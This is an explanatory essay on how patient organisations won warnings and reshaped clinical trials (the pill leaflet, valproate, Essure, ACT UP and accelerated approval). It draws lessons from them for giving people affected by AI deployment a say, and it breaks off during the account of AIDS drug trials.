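# Patient Advocacy Groups as a Model for Affected-Party Input into AI Deployment

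## Patient organisations, affected parties and degrees of influence

A patient organisation represents people who have an illness or have been harmed by a treatment, and is run by or for them. Since about 1970, these organisations have won warnings on medicines, changed how researchers run clinical trials and helped set standards for health information. They started with no formal role in any of this. Companies made the medicines, officials approved them, and patients took what their doctors prescribed.

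People affected by artificial intelligence are now in a similar position. One company, the developer, builds a system, and a deployer such as a hospital, employer or welfare office puts it to use. The system then changes the lives of people who had no say in either step. Affected parties are all those whose lives a product or system changes, whether or not they chose to use it. Patients are an attractive model for them because patients gained some influence. It is unclear which of the patients' routes to influence exist for people affected by AI, and whether those routes work.

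### The kinds of patient organisation and what they want

*Patient organizations involvement in healthcare* (Gentilini, Parvanova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies from Europe and North America and found broad agreement that a patient organisation is non-profit, represents patients and their carers, and draws most of its members from them. The groups otherwise have little in common. Some are local and some international, as *Collective forward-looking responsibility of patient advocacy organizations* notes, and some cover a single condition while others cover many.

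Disease charities are the most familiar kind of patient organisation. They advise families, raise money for research and lobby for treatments and services, usually on good terms with doctors and often with drug companies. Many were founded by relatives or professionals. A study of dementia groups, *Patient Representation and Advocacy for Alzheimer Disease in Germany and Israel*, distinguishes organisations *for* people with a condition, founded by carers or professionals, from organisations *of* them, whose founders and members have the condition themselves. When professionals or service providers speak in place of the people affected, it is called proxy participation. This is sometimes unavoidable, as in late-stage dementia, but a carer's interests are not always the same as a patient's.

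Activist groups want a change in who decides. *Towards a feminist philosophy of engagements in health-related research* describes how the women's health movement, from the 1960s on, demanded knowledge about women's own bodies that doctors had largely kept to themselves. It also describes how AIDS activists in the 1980s taught themselves medical science and became some of the first "expert patients". Such groups differ in the reforms they want. *Embodied Health Movements and Challenges to the Dominant Epidemiological Paradigm* (Zavestoski, Morello-Frosch and colleagues, 2004) sorts health movements by what they address: access to care, the experience of illness (including illnesses that doctors dispute), or unequal health between groups.

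Other groups form only after a product has injured people. Parents of children born with damaged limbs after their mothers took thalidomide, a sedative first sold in 1957, formed societies in Britain and West Germany in the early 1960s. These groups want compensation, and a warning or withdrawal to prevent further injuries.

These aims can conflict, most sharply over how fast a regulator should approve new medicines. In *FDA Delays Have Consequences My Daughter Can't Survive*, Milburn (2026), writing as the mother of a child with Sanfilippo syndrome, an inherited disease that damages the brain from early childhood, argues that delays at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lead to deaths. The agency's acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, accepts much of this complaint in the FDA's *Delivering Answers and Hope for Rare Disease Families* (2026). He says that nearly 95 percent of rare-disease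 patients have no approved treatment, and he promotes a new, more flexible framework for reviewing their medicines. Doctors for America (2026), an association of physicians and trainees, responded that companies can have flexibility in how they gather evidence but must still show that a drug works.

Both sides claim to speak for patients, and both have a point, because delaying a good drug and approving a bad one hurt different people. Patients who are ill today know that a delay hurts them, but the future victims of a bad drug cannot yet know who they are, so they cannot organise until afterwards. The waiting patients also have richer allies. An analyst cited in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) thought the new framework might spare investors some of their "guessing game" over approvals. Drug companies already pay many patient groups, and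 estimates of the share that take industry money range from 20 to 83 percent, according to Gentilini and colleagues.

### How a medicine reaches the market

In the United States, a company may not sell a new medicine until the FDA has judged the evidence for it, a rule called approval before release. The FDA's *Drug Approval Process* sets out the steps. The company tests the compound on animals, then submits a plan for testing it on people. Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 80 healthy volunteers, mainly to check for side effects. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works in hundreds of patients, and Phase 3 in thousands. The FDA's *Drug Approval* case study estimates that these trials take six to seven years. The company then files an application. The FDA's *Step 4* explains that the agency has 6 to 10 months to decide on a complete application, and that it works with the company on the label,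 the official text on the drug's uses and risks. Once the drug is on sale, the company must submit regular safety updates, and doctors and patients can report harms. The FDA can respond with a new warning, limits on use or, rarely, withdrawal.

Campaigners can try to influence this sequence at four points, and at each they know which office can say no. The first, the trial plan, may matter most because it sets the endpoint, the outcome used to decide whether the drug works. For serious diseases the FDA sometimes accepts a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory or imaging measure such as a cell count in place of survival, which can bring approval forward. But in the agency's own outline, only the FDA and the company meet to discuss the large Phase 3 trials. Outsiders have more access at the second point, the approval stage. There the FDA may convene an advisory committee, which hears public comments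 and includes a patient representative, but it does so only when the application raises questions that need more advice, and the agency still makes the decision. The other two points are the label and the later safety review, the natural targets for people whom a drug has already hurt.

### What it means to have a say

"Input" can mean anything from filling in a survey to holding a veto. The best-known attempt to classify these forms is *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) by Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a US programme for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods. The paper defines participation as a redistribution of power to people who lack it, and ranks eight versions by how much power citizens really get.

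The bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, are not participation. Under manipulation, officials appoint citizens to committees to win their support. Under therapy, they treat citizens as the problem. Arnstein's example is a father in Pennsylvania whose baby died after a hospital doctor sent the child home with advice to give it sugar water. He complained to the local anti-poverty agency, whose board invited him to child-care sessions for parents instead of investigating the hospital. Arnstein calls the next three rungs, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism because officials can still do as they please. At a consultation meeting in New Haven, organisers asked 300 residents to raise their hands if they favoured a health clinic, which an observer compared to asking who favours motherhood.

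Real power begins at the sixth rung, partnership, and continues through delegated power to citizen control. In Philadelphia, residents threatened to protest against the city's funding application and then rewrote its section on participation. Arnstein reports that they won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month for their own organisers and planners, and that no plan could go to the city council until they had reviewed it and settled any disagreement. New Haven's residents later won a majority, with eleven of twenty-one seats. Federal law still left the final veto with the city councils. Only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared power significantly, and all but one of those did so because of pressure from angry residents. Partnership worked best where residents had an organised base that could hold its leaders to account, money to pay those leaders,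 and experts they could hire and fire.

Arnstein admitted that real life might have 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. Archon Fung, a political scientist, had a more basic objection. The ladder, argues Fung (2006), in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, mixes up a measurement (how much influence people have) with a judgement (more is better). Sometimes advice is enough. If officials only need to learn where the shoe pinches, the wearer has to complain, not take over the shop. Fung would replace the ladder with three separate questions:

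- Who takes part? A meeting open to all tends to attract richer and better-educated people. Organisers can instead recruit from groups that seldom come, draw names at random, or rely on unpaid volunteers with a deep interest or paid representatives of organised interests.
- How do they deliberate? Most people at public hearings just listen. Others state a view, bargain, or reason together towards a decision.
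- What authority do they hold? At the low end participants learn something and change nothing. Above that they may sway public opinion, advise officials, govern jointly with them, or decide outright.

Fung accepts purely advisory bodies in some cases, but he finds that officials who benefit from the existing arrangement typically ignore them. He contrasts this with Porto Alegre in Brazil, which from 1989 moved decisions on its capital budget from the city council to open neighbourhood assemblies. The share of neighbourhoods with running water rose from 75 to 98 percent, though there is no comparison city and the assemblies may not account for all of the rise. Poorer residents turned out in greater numbers than richer ones, which is unusual.

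A shorter scale of authority is enough to compare patients with people affected by AI. Suppose a hospital plans to buy software that uses each arriving patient's symptoms to recommend how soon a doctor should see them.

| Step | What patients have | What the hospital can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | A notice in the waiting room says that software helps to order the queue | Whatever it likes, once the notice is up |
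| Consulted | A survey and an open evening before the purchase | Read the answers and buy the tool unchanged |
| Seated | One place on the twelve-member committee that chooses the tool | Outvote the patient member |
| Required before a decision | A patient panel must review the tool's error rates and give an opinion before anyone switches it on | Overrule the panel, but not skip it |
| Able to refuse | The panel can block the tool or have it switched off | Change the tool until the panel agrees, or do without |

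The first three steps give consultative input, which the decision-maker collects and is free to ignore. The last two give binding input, which the decision-maker cannot bypass without breaking the law or a contract. The distinction is less clear than it looks in the table. A group with one of twelve committee seats has little influence compared with one that holds a majority of eleven out of twenty-one. A compulsory review can become a formality if nobody has to respond to it. Refusal by an individual patient is also weaker than collective refusal. She may ask for a nurse to assess her without the software, which protects her but leaves the tool in use for everyone else.

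*Improving the hospital or immunizing its organization* describes a hospital patient council that reserves a seat for a patient association. At a 2019 meeting, the association's representative spoke of wanting to create "common positions" for the members to defend. The FDA's recent dealings with rare-disease families rank one step lower, at consultation. The FDA's *Lessons Learned from our Roundtable with Rare Disease Advocates* (2026) describes a round table where agency leaders met 15 advocates. In October, 75 members of that community gave feedback at a public meeting on the new framework. Diamantas says the agency will use what it heard. Doctors for America asked to speak at the meeting but could not get a slot.

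A group on a low step of the scale can still get a good result. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents who shopped at expensive local stores needed consumer education. The residents, who were only being consulted, explained that those stores gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Groups with no place on the scale can also win changes through protest and publicity. A claim of success therefore needs evidence of what a group changed, not just of the step it occupied.

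### Users and decision subjects

In the hospital example, the nurse at the desk is the software's user. The person in the waiting room is a decision subject, an affected party whom the system helps make a decision about. So is a welfare applicant whom an algorithm scores for fraud. Decision subjects did not choose the system, often never see it, and may not know it exists. A chatbot user can at least see the product and complain about it or stop using it.

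The case for giving decision subjects a say, whether or not they are customers, rests on what political theorists call the principle of affected interests, which holds that people should have some influence over decisions that affect them. Fung (2013) discusses it in *The Principle of Affected Interests and Inclusion in Democratic Governance*. Applied to AI, the principle covers a very large number of people, and researchers disagree on how to divide them up. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) count parents affected by a child-welfare algorithm as primary stakeholders, because the effect on them is direct. Secondary stakeholders are people with a less clear connection, such as those whose online posts become training data. The paper builds its own ladder from the literature and interviews with 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers.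 On this ladder, people must first be informed, can then consent, and only after that gain the capacity to shape the outcome.

Decision subjects have trouble at the first of those rungs because they may not know that they belong to an affected group. Someone who falls ill after taking a pill can usually name it and find the manufacturer from the packet. A diagnosis tells patients who else could join a disease charity, and the residents Arnstein described knew which neighbourhood they lived in. But an applicant who loses a benefit because of a score may see only a rejection letter, with no indication that a thousand others were rejected for the same reason.

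## How patients won warnings on medicines and devices

A woman who fell ill on the contraceptive pill in the 1960s knew what she had taken but could not easily learn that other users were ill too. Anne St. C., a mother of three in Buffalo, New York, had attacks of dizziness and double vision and rang her gynaecologist to ask whether the pill was safe. He snapped that he would never have prescribed it otherwise. Eight days later she had a stroke and survived. The journalist Barbara Seaman told her story in *The Doctors' Case Against the Pill* (1969), and Miranker's *Side Effects May Include* retells it to show how little information reached patients at the time.

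Patients won a leaflet in every packet of the contraceptive pill, tight restrictions on the epilepsy drug valproate, and a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, on the sterilisation implant Essure. Each took years. The effects of the warnings are harder to show.

### The contraceptive pill

The FDA approved Enovid, made by G. D. Searle, as a contraceptive in 1960. According to the agency's historian, Junod (1998), in *FDA's Approval of the First Oral Contraceptive, Enovid*, nobody foresaw that it could cause dangerous blood clots, and researchers needed almost a decade to prove the link. The FDA based its safety decision on 132 women who had taken the pill for one to three years, according to Fifth Estate's *The Birth of Conspiracy* (1970), an activist's account of the affair. A clot that affects one user in several thousand would probably not appear in a group that small.

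The first signs of harm came from individual doctors. In 1961 Edmond Kassouf told Searle about a patient who had developed phlebitis, an inflamed vein, while taking the company's birth control pill, Enovid. Searle replied that there was "no evidence to implicate the pill". The FDA's advisers reported in 1966 that they had found no proof of danger either, according to *1970년대 초 FDA의 정보 공개 규제 도입* (이, 2019), a history of the agency's first rules on informing patients. In 1968 British researchers found clots seven to ten times as often in pill users as in other women. An American study published in August 1969 found them 4.4 times as often. The risk to any one woman was still small, and many doctors thought the benefits outweighed it.

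Doctors already had some of this information. The insert for one popular brand of the pill listed more than 50 side effects, but doctors or pharmacists usually removed it before women saw the packet. In a 1970 Gallup poll that PBS's *The Pill and the Doctor/Patient Relationship* cites, two-thirds of women said their doctors had never warned them of the risks. Some doctors kept quiet on purpose. Robert Kistner of Harvard Medical School, testifying for Searle in a lawsuit, said that "if you tell them they might get headaches, they will get headaches."

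Readers of Seaman's magazine columns wrote to her about bloating, weight gain and lost sex drive, and some blamed themselves for being "frigid", according to Oberlin College's *Opening Eyes*. After her book came out, she pressed Gaylord Nelson, a senator already investigating the drug industry, to look into the pill, and he opened hearings in January 1970. Members of D.C. Women's Liberation, an activist collective, were discussing whether to attend when several of them discovered that they had all had side effects from the pill, according to the Society for Menstrual Cycle Research's *How the pill gave birth to the women's health movement* (2010).

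Nelson had called doctors and scientists on both sides but nobody to speak as a user of the pill. The only women who testified were two physicians, according to Women and Social Movements' *Senator Nelson's 'Pill Hearings'*. The activists asked to testify, and Nelson refused, though he promised "top priority" to any drug company that wanted to speak. About 30 women then interrupted the sessions with questions from the floor. They wanted informed consent rather than a ban on the pill. After security officers removed them, a witness from the National Institutes of Health told the committee that the women had something important to say.

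On 4 March, the last day, the FDA's commissioner, Charles Edwards, announced that every packet would contain a patient package insert, a leaflet written for the user. Five months earlier his predecessor, Herbert Ley, had said women did not need better information because doctors supervised them well enough. It is hard to know how much the protesters contributed to this reversal, since the American clot study had already come out and Ley himself changed his mind after leaving office. But until then the FDA had sent its warnings to doctors, and the women demanded that it tell users directly and made sure that reporters noticed.

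Edwards brought a draft of about 600 words to the hearings. When the FDA published its proposal in April, the American Medical Association (AMA) and most other doctors' groups objected that frightened patients would refuse prescriptions and lose trust in their doctors. Drug makers disputed the link with clots and feared a precedent for every other medicine. Planned Parenthood, which campaigns for access to contraception, expected women to give up the pill and have unwanted pregnancies. Supporters sent more than 700 letters asking for more detail, but the text that the FDA required in June gave less. It was a few short paragraphs long and identified only one specific danger, "abnormal blood clotting which can be fatal". Women had to ask their doctors for a booklet to learn about the others.

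Historians disagree about why the FDA gave way. Elizabeth Siegel Watkins, in *On the Pill*, accuses it of quietly taking the industry's side. Another view is that doctors were the bigger obstacle. The agency had only recently taken over the policing of drugs already on sale from the AMA, and a leaflet let it act without withdrawing the pill or telling doctors what to prescribe. Either way, the 700 letters were only consultative input.

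The victory was also limited to the United States. Mother Jones' *No Comment* (1979) printed the American label for Ovulen, another Searle pill, beside a promotional booklet that the company distributed in Colombia. The label warned that clots could kill, but the booklet told Colombian readers that there was no significant increase in clotting among users.

The hearings led some women to stop taking the pill before anyone had seen a leaflet. In a Gallup poll at the time, 87 percent of women had heard of the hearings. About 18 percent had recently stopped taking the pill, a third of them because of the hearings. The fall in use lasted about three months, according to Women and Social Movements' *Disruption*.

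In 1975 the FDA surveyed 1,720 current and 949 former users of the pill about the leaflet. *Patient Package Inserts*, a paper by the FDA specialist Morris, reports that the great majority of users said they had received and read it. But only 54 percent of those readers remembered clotting when interviewers asked for the pill's most important side effect. Only about a third of users had received the longer booklet, so most never saw the information that the FDA had left out of the packet. The agency eventually restored this information. In December 1976 it announced a plan to give every user a detailed brochure, as NZPA's *U.S. warning on the pill* reported. The new rule took effect in April 1978, giving women something close to Edwards's first draft after an eight-year wait.

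In March 1970 the FDA also told doctors to prescribe as little oestrogen as possible. A lower dose may have prevented more clots than either version of the leaflet, because it protects a woman whether or not she reads the warning.

### The abandoned plan for other medicines

In March 1975 a coalition including the Consumers Union and the National Organization for Women petitioned the FDA to require leaflets for all prescription drugs. The coalition argued that doctors often fail to explain a drug's risks and that patients forget what they hear. The agency asked for comments and received more than 1,000, about 750 of them from consumers in favour. Professionals were divided. According to Morris, they worried that patients might be too scared to take drugs they needed, might treat themselves without a doctor, or might sue.

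The FDA sided with the consumers in 1980 and issued a final rule requiring leaflets with new prescriptions. Two years later it withdrew the rule as too costly, burdensome and contrary to a 1981 presidential order on new regulations, according to RAPS's *Evolution of Patient-Oriented Labeling for Prescription Medicines*. Voluntary schemes replaced it, and the FDA found their leaflets varied widely in usefulness. In 1995 it proposed compulsory "Medication Guides", but only for products with serious risks. The following year, Congress made the wider effort a voluntary private programme.

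The pill's leaflet survived all this. A group of injured and angry users backed it, while a leaflet for every drug would have helped almost everyone a little, which may be why nobody fought as hard for the wider plan. The episode also shows how little control the petitioners had, since a change of president undid the result after they had won the consultation.

### Valproate

Britain was slower to trust patients with written warnings. On 9 March 1970, five days after Edwards's announcement, the minister responsible for health, Richard Crossman, rejected a manufacturer's leaflet on the pill's hazards. Hansard (1970) records that he did not think it "the best way" to warn an individual patient. Officials had worried about alarming women since at least 1965. That year Bill Inman, a British drug-safety official, corresponded with a researcher who suspected that hormone pregnancy tests harmed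 the foetus. Inman privately agreed that the tests were not essential, but his superiors advised him to keep quiet. According to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*, he feared that publicity would cause a panic among users of the pill, because the tests resembled it in composition.

There was the same reluctance to warn patients about valproate, which doctors in Britain have prescribed for epilepsy since the 1970s. Campaigners later found official papers from 1973 in which the government's drug-safety advisers agreed to tell doctors about a possible risk in pregnancy but to keep it off the package insert, where patients might see it. In 1982 French researchers linked the drug to spina bifida, a defect of the spine. Later studies found that about one in ten babies exposed in the womb had a physical malformation, and 30 to 40 percent of exposed children had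 developmental problems, such as delayed speech or autism. The developmental problems took longer to recognise because they appeared years after birth, and doctors could put them down to the mother's epilepsy or to chance.

British families first sued the manufacturer, Sanofi, but their case collapsed in 2010 after they lost their legal aid. Two of the mothers, Janet Williams and Emma Murphy, founded a campaign called INFACT in 2012 and turned to ministers and regulators. In France, Marine Martin led a similar group. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) strengthened its warnings about valproate in 2014, but many women did not receive them. In a 2017 survey by three British epilepsy charities, 18 percent of women taking the drug did not know that it could harm a baby, and 68 percent had received none of the new safety materials.

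France asked the EMA to review valproate again, and on 26 September 2017 the agency held its first public hearing. Mothers and patient groups described what had happened to them and proposed remedies. Unlike the women at Nelson's hearings, they spoke as invited witnesses. The agency still made the decision, but the result was much stronger than a leaflet. From 2018, 36 years after the French study, doctors could not prescribe valproate to a woman able to have children unless she was on a pregnancy prevention programme. The programme required effective contraception, a specialist's review every year and a signed form acknowledging the risk. Manufacturers also had to put a visual warning on the box.

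The British government had meanwhile asked Julia Cumberlege, a former health minister, to investigate valproate, hormone pregnancy tests and pelvic mesh, an implant that had injured many women. Her review, *First Do No Harm* (2020), drew on accounts from more than 700 affected people and concluded that the health system had failed to listen to them. She recommended an independent patient safety commissioner and payments to the families. The government apologised and created the commissioner's post, but refused to set up a compensation scheme. In February 2024 the first commissioner, Henrietta Hughes, recommended an initial £100,000 for each person harmed by valproate. A year later the government had still not set up a scheme, although campaigners had long since changed how doctors prescribed the drug.

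### Essure

Essure was a pair of small metal coils that a doctor placed in a woman's fallopian tubes without a surgical incision. Scar tissue grew around the coils and blocked the tubes. The FDA approved Essure in November 2002. Some women later reported chronic pain, heavy bleeding and coils that had broken or moved. Many said their doctors had dismissed the idea that the implant was responsible.

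In 2011 Angie Firmalino, a New York woman whose coils had injured her, started a Facebook group to warn her friends. The group grew to more than 30,000 members, who compared symptoms, found surgeons willing to remove the coils and urged each other to report their injuries to the FDA. The agency had received 943 reports by October 2013, when the coils had been on the market for almost eleven years, and 5,093 by the end of May 2015.

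Such reports cannot show how common an injury is, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported and a campaign brings in old cases alongside new ones. Better evidence came in October 2015 from *Safety and Efficacy of Hysteroscopic Sterilization Compared with Laparoscopic Sterilization*, by Mao and colleagues. The study compared more than 8,000 women in New York State who had the implant with about 44,000 who had conventional surgery. Within a year, 2.4 percent of the implant group needed another operation, compared with 0.2 percent of the surgery group. Unintended pregnancies were about equally common in both groups.

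A few weeks earlier, on 24 September, the FDA had convened a panel of outside experts, and members of the Facebook group testified. Many wanted the agency to take Essure off the market. In February 2016 the agency instead required a boxed warning, proposed a checklist for doctor and patient to go through and sign before the procedure, and ordered the manufacturer, Bayer, to run a new safety study. A bill in Congress to withdraw Essure's approval did not pass.

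In April 2018 the FDA said that some women were still not getting the information in the checklist, and it restricted sales of Essure to doctors who agreed to use it with patients. By then American sales had fallen by about 70 percent. Bayer announced in July that it would stop selling Essure at the end of the year, citing poor sales and denying that safety was the reason. The women who had asked for Essure to be taken off the market got that outcome, although the FDA never ordered it. Two years later Bayer agreed to pay about $1.6 billion to settle most of the 39,000 American claims, without admitting fault.

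### Whether warnings change behaviour

Essure's sales fell after its boxed warning, but lawsuits and news coverage came at the same time and could have caused much of the decline. Publicity had reduced use of the pill in 1970 without any leaflet. *Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina et al., 2012) reviewed 49 studies of FDA warnings and found no consistent pattern. Some warnings had a strong and immediate effect, while many had a delayed effect or none.

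Understanding a leaflet might matter more than receiving it. *New labeling for the Pill* describes a European study in which about 30 percent of women who understood little or none of the insert missed one or more pills per pack, while women who understood it missed fewer. This is weak evidence that better leaflets would help, because people who read instructions carefully may also be more careful about taking their pills. But it explains why regulators later became interested in testing leaflets on readers.

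A warning can also frighten patients into stopping drugs they need. In 2003 and 2004 the FDA warned that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts in children and teenagers. *Changes in Antidepressant Use by Young People and Suicidal Behavior after FDA Warnings and Media Coverage* (Lu et al., 2014) found that adolescents' use of the drugs then fell by 31 percent relative to the earlier trend, and that poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by 22 percent. Use fell among adults too, though the warnings were not about them. Critics replied that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts, and the study found no change in completed suicides. Even so, it lends some support to the doctors who opposed the pill's leaflet in 1970. Stopping valproate is seriously dangerous because uncontrolled seizures can kill.

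D.C. Women's Liberation wanted women to decide with the facts, so a woman who reads about the clots and keeps taking the pill has made the kind of choice the group demanded. By that standard, the share who remembered the clotting risk is a better measure of the leaflet than the number who gave up the pill, though 54 percent is still a poor result.

### Whether warnings shift responsibility to patients

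Alan Guttmacher, the president of Planned Parenthood, objected in 1970 that the leaflet would burden women with a decision that belonged to their doctors, who were responsible if it went wrong. His objection was paternalistic, but it identified a real problem, because a company that has warned a patient can argue that she accepted the risk. The problem is worse because a woman gets the insert with her pills, after she has decided to take them. Doctors therefore cannot rely on it for informed consent, as LSU Law Center's *Legally Mandated Warnings for Oral Contraceptives* points out. Women signed the Essure checklist before the procedure, which corrected the timing, but their signatures could also help a doctor or manufacturer they later sued.

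Courts have sometimes held a company liable even though it issued a warning. Carole MacDonald, who took the birth control pill in Massachusetts, had a stroke in 1976. Her packet contained the FDA's wording about fatal clots, and the longer booklet mentioned clots in the brain, but neither used the word "stroke". She said she would not have taken the pill if they had. In 1985 the state's highest court upheld a jury's verdict against the manufacturer, Ortho. It ruled that the company had a duty to warn users directly, and that a jury could find the warning inadequate even if it met the FDA's requirements.

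Regulators can also attach duties to a warning. Under the 1978 rule, a pharmacist who failed to hand over the pill's leaflet risked up to a year in prison or a $1,000 fine, according to *The Patient Package Insert and Pharmacist Liability* (Walker, 1979). Since January 2024, British doctors may not start anyone under 55 on valproate unless two specialists independently agree that nothing else is effective or tolerable, or that the reproductive risks do not apply. That rule gives the work to people trained to do it, so patients get a second opinion even if they never read the leaflet.

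A warning alone is most useful to someone with an alternative. A woman who read in 1970 that the pill could cause clots could switch to a diaphragm, though it was less reliable. A woman whose seizures respond only to valproate has a much harder choice. A welfare applicant with a fraud score may have no choice, because even a clear notice about the scoring system's error rate would not let her apply to a different welfare office.

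## How patients changed the design of clinical trials

In the mid-1980s, people with AIDS had almost no medicines. HIV, the virus that causes the disease, destroys the immune system, and no approved drug acted against it until AZT reached the market in 1987. AIDS activists therefore wanted medicines released sooner, unlike the many women injured by Essure who wanted that device withdrawn. To get the medicines, the activists had to change clinical trials, which patients had long joined as subjects but had little part in planning.

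### The FDA protest and access outside trials

The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) formed in New York in 1987 and soon had chapters across the United States. It first concentrated on the FDA, which it saw as the main obstacle to new drugs. Patients were already importing unapproved medicines through "buyers clubs", and in July 1988 the agency agreed to allow imports of small quantities for personal use. The activists wanted much more, and on 11 October more than a thousand of them protested at the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. Some lay down holding mock tombstones, one of which read "I got the placebo. R.I.P." Police arrested about 200 people.

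The organisers had also written a 35-page handbook that explained the approval process to the demonstrators. They wanted patients to get drugs as soon as Phase 1 trials showed the drugs were safe. They called placebo trials unethical, and they wanted trials to admit women, people of colour and drug users, and to let participants take medicines that prevent other infections. When a smaller group met FDA officials two weeks later, it raised a few priorities instead of the full list.

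Ellen Cooper, who ran the agency's antiviral division, argued that if patients could get an experimental drug through early access, few would join a trial of it, and nobody would learn whether it worked. Martin Delaney of Project Inform, a treatment information group in San Francisco, replied that the restrictions were already ruining the trials. Desperate patients were bribing their way in, secretly taking other medicines, and pooling their pills so that nobody got only placebo. He said people with another source of the drug would be more likely to volunteer for the right reasons and follow the rules.

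Delaney's argument appealed to researchers because it was about the quality of their data. In June 1989 it persuaded Anthony Fauci, who headed the federal institute in charge of AIDS trials. He backed parallel track, a scheme devised by Jim Eigo and other New York activists to supply drugs still in Phase 2 to patients who could not take part in the trial.

### How lay people became credible

Few of the activists had any scientific training. The sociologist Steven Epstein (1995), in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, attributes their influence to four tactics, the most important of which was learning the language of medicine. Mark Harrington, a scriptwriter who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he did not know, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for ACT UP's members. Brenda Lein, a San Francisco activist, read a foot-high stack of papers on one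 drug about ten times before it made sense. Douglas Richman, a virologist, said that Harrington's first talk to researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but he later called Harrington an important contributor.

The activists also became accepted as representatives of what patients wanted. This gave them power because a trial needs volunteers who will enrol and then take the pills they are assigned. Investigators who ignored ACT UP risked demonstrations and a shortage of volunteers. People affected by AI seldom have this kind of leverage because a system can often be used on them without their cooperation, as when a welfare office scores applicants for fraud.

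Activists also combined moral arguments with scientific ones. In 1989 Black and Latino people made up 42 percent of American adults with AIDS but only 20 percent of the participants in the main federal trials. Activists said this was unfair, since a trial might be a patient's only way to get a promising drug, and that it was bad science, because doctors would prescribe the drug to people unlike the trial participants. Researchers who wanted a uniform group of subjects had to answer both arguments.

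Finally, the activists took sides in an existing dispute among scientists. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a Yale professor, had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use similar patients to get a clean result, from "pragmatic" ones, which accept the variation of ordinary medical practice. Most AIDS researchers leaned towards fastidious trials. Researchers at one New York site screened 150 people for trials of the drug ddI and found three eligible. Epstein quotes Terry Sutton, an activist who was losing his sight to an infection, as complaining that "you only get to be a pure subject once." Sutton could not enter a trial of a drug for the infection because he had already tried another.

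Some government statisticians agreed with the activists. Susan Ellenberg, the chief statistician for the federal AIDS trials, picked up ACT UP's research agenda at a conference in Montreal in 1989. She disagreed with much of it but found parts so sensible that she wondered why the trials didn't already work that way. She invited activists to join her working group. Her colleague David Byar saw no statistical reason to bar participants from taking other medicines, as long as researchers assigned treatments at random, because chance would spread the other medicines across the groups. He also saw no statistical reason to exclude people with abnormal test results.

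Some activists changed their minds too, after Byar persuaded them that a placebo is sometimes the quickest way to a useful answer. By 1991 Eigo, who had once seen no need for placebos, accepted them in certain short trials. In October 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two articles that endorsed broad entry criteria, one by Byar and other statisticians and one by a leading AIDS researcher. Byar's group also called for patients' organisations to help plan trials. Cancer researchers had followed many of these practices for years, and the activists got AIDS researchers to use methods that statisticians already thought were sound.

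### Seats on the trial network's committees

Even with advice on individual trials, researchers still decided which drugs to test. The committees of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, the federal network, made those decisions, and most of their members were scientists who ran the network's studies. After ACT UP members walked uninvited into a meeting in late 1989, officials offered them an advisory body. The activists wanted more and campaigned for another year. In May 1990, a thousand people demonstrated at the National Institutes of Health, and police arrested 82 of them.

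Fauci then overruled the reluctant researchers. He opened all the network's meetings and gave each of 22 community representatives a regular seat on a committee, including the executive committee that controlled funding. Epstein records that activists, who had previously only been consulted, became full voting members. The scientists could still outvote them.

These seats did not help all patients equally. The leading treatment activists were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men. Women in ACT UP had to stage a sit-in to get a meeting with officials whom the men saw routinely. One activist who later trained as a doctor told Epstein, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." As the committee members learned more science, they also grew apart from other activists, and Epstein describes a new divide in the movement between "lay expert" and "lay lay" members.

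### Surrogate endpoints and accelerated approval

Better-designed trials could still take years, because the FDA wanted to see whether a drug prevented deaths or serious infections. Activists, particularly in San Francisco, proposed counting CD4 cells instead. HIV depletes these immune cells, and a drug might raise their number within weeks.

Ellenberg pointed out that although a low CD4 count predicted that a patient would get sicker, a drug that raised the count would not necessarily keep the patient well. Doctors had already made a similar mistake in heart medicine. They had used certain drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, assuming this would save lives, but a trial found that the drugs made sudden death more likely.

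The FDA's advisers nevertheless endorsed CD4 counts for drugs of the same type as AZT in February 1991. In July they voted five to two to recommend ddI. Deborah Cotton of Harvard Medical School, who voted against it, feared that companies would seek approval with inadequate data and that patients would abandon the trials still under way. David Barr of ACT UP had conceded in February that they might later discover a mistake, but said that "the choice on the other side is no treatment." By April 1992, a completed trial had shown that ddI helped patients, and the drug's approval had not stopped the trial from finishing.

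That month the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, made the approach official under the name accelerated approval. A company could sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, but it had to run further trials to confirm the benefit, and the agency could withdraw the drug if those trials failed. The next drug, ddC, was approved on these terms for use with AZT. As many as 10,000 Americans may already have been taking versions of it made in underground laboratories.

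### Concorde and the dispute over saquinavir

Doubts about CD4 counts grew in April 1993, when European researchers released the first results of Concorde, the largest and longest trial of AZT in people who had HIV but no symptoms. They had assigned 877 people to take the drug at once and 872 to wait until they fell ill. Immediate treatment raised CD4 counts, as expected. But after three years, 92 percent of those treated at once were alive, compared with 93 percent of those who waited, and the two groups fell ill at similar rates.

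Supporters of early treatment had some reasonable objections. Concorde used twice what had become the usual dose, and 282 people in the waiting group had started AZT early, which could have hidden a small benefit. Two months later, though, an American trial of the approved combination of AZT and ddC had a similar result. Patients on both drugs had larger rises in CD4 cells than those on one, but they did not live longer.

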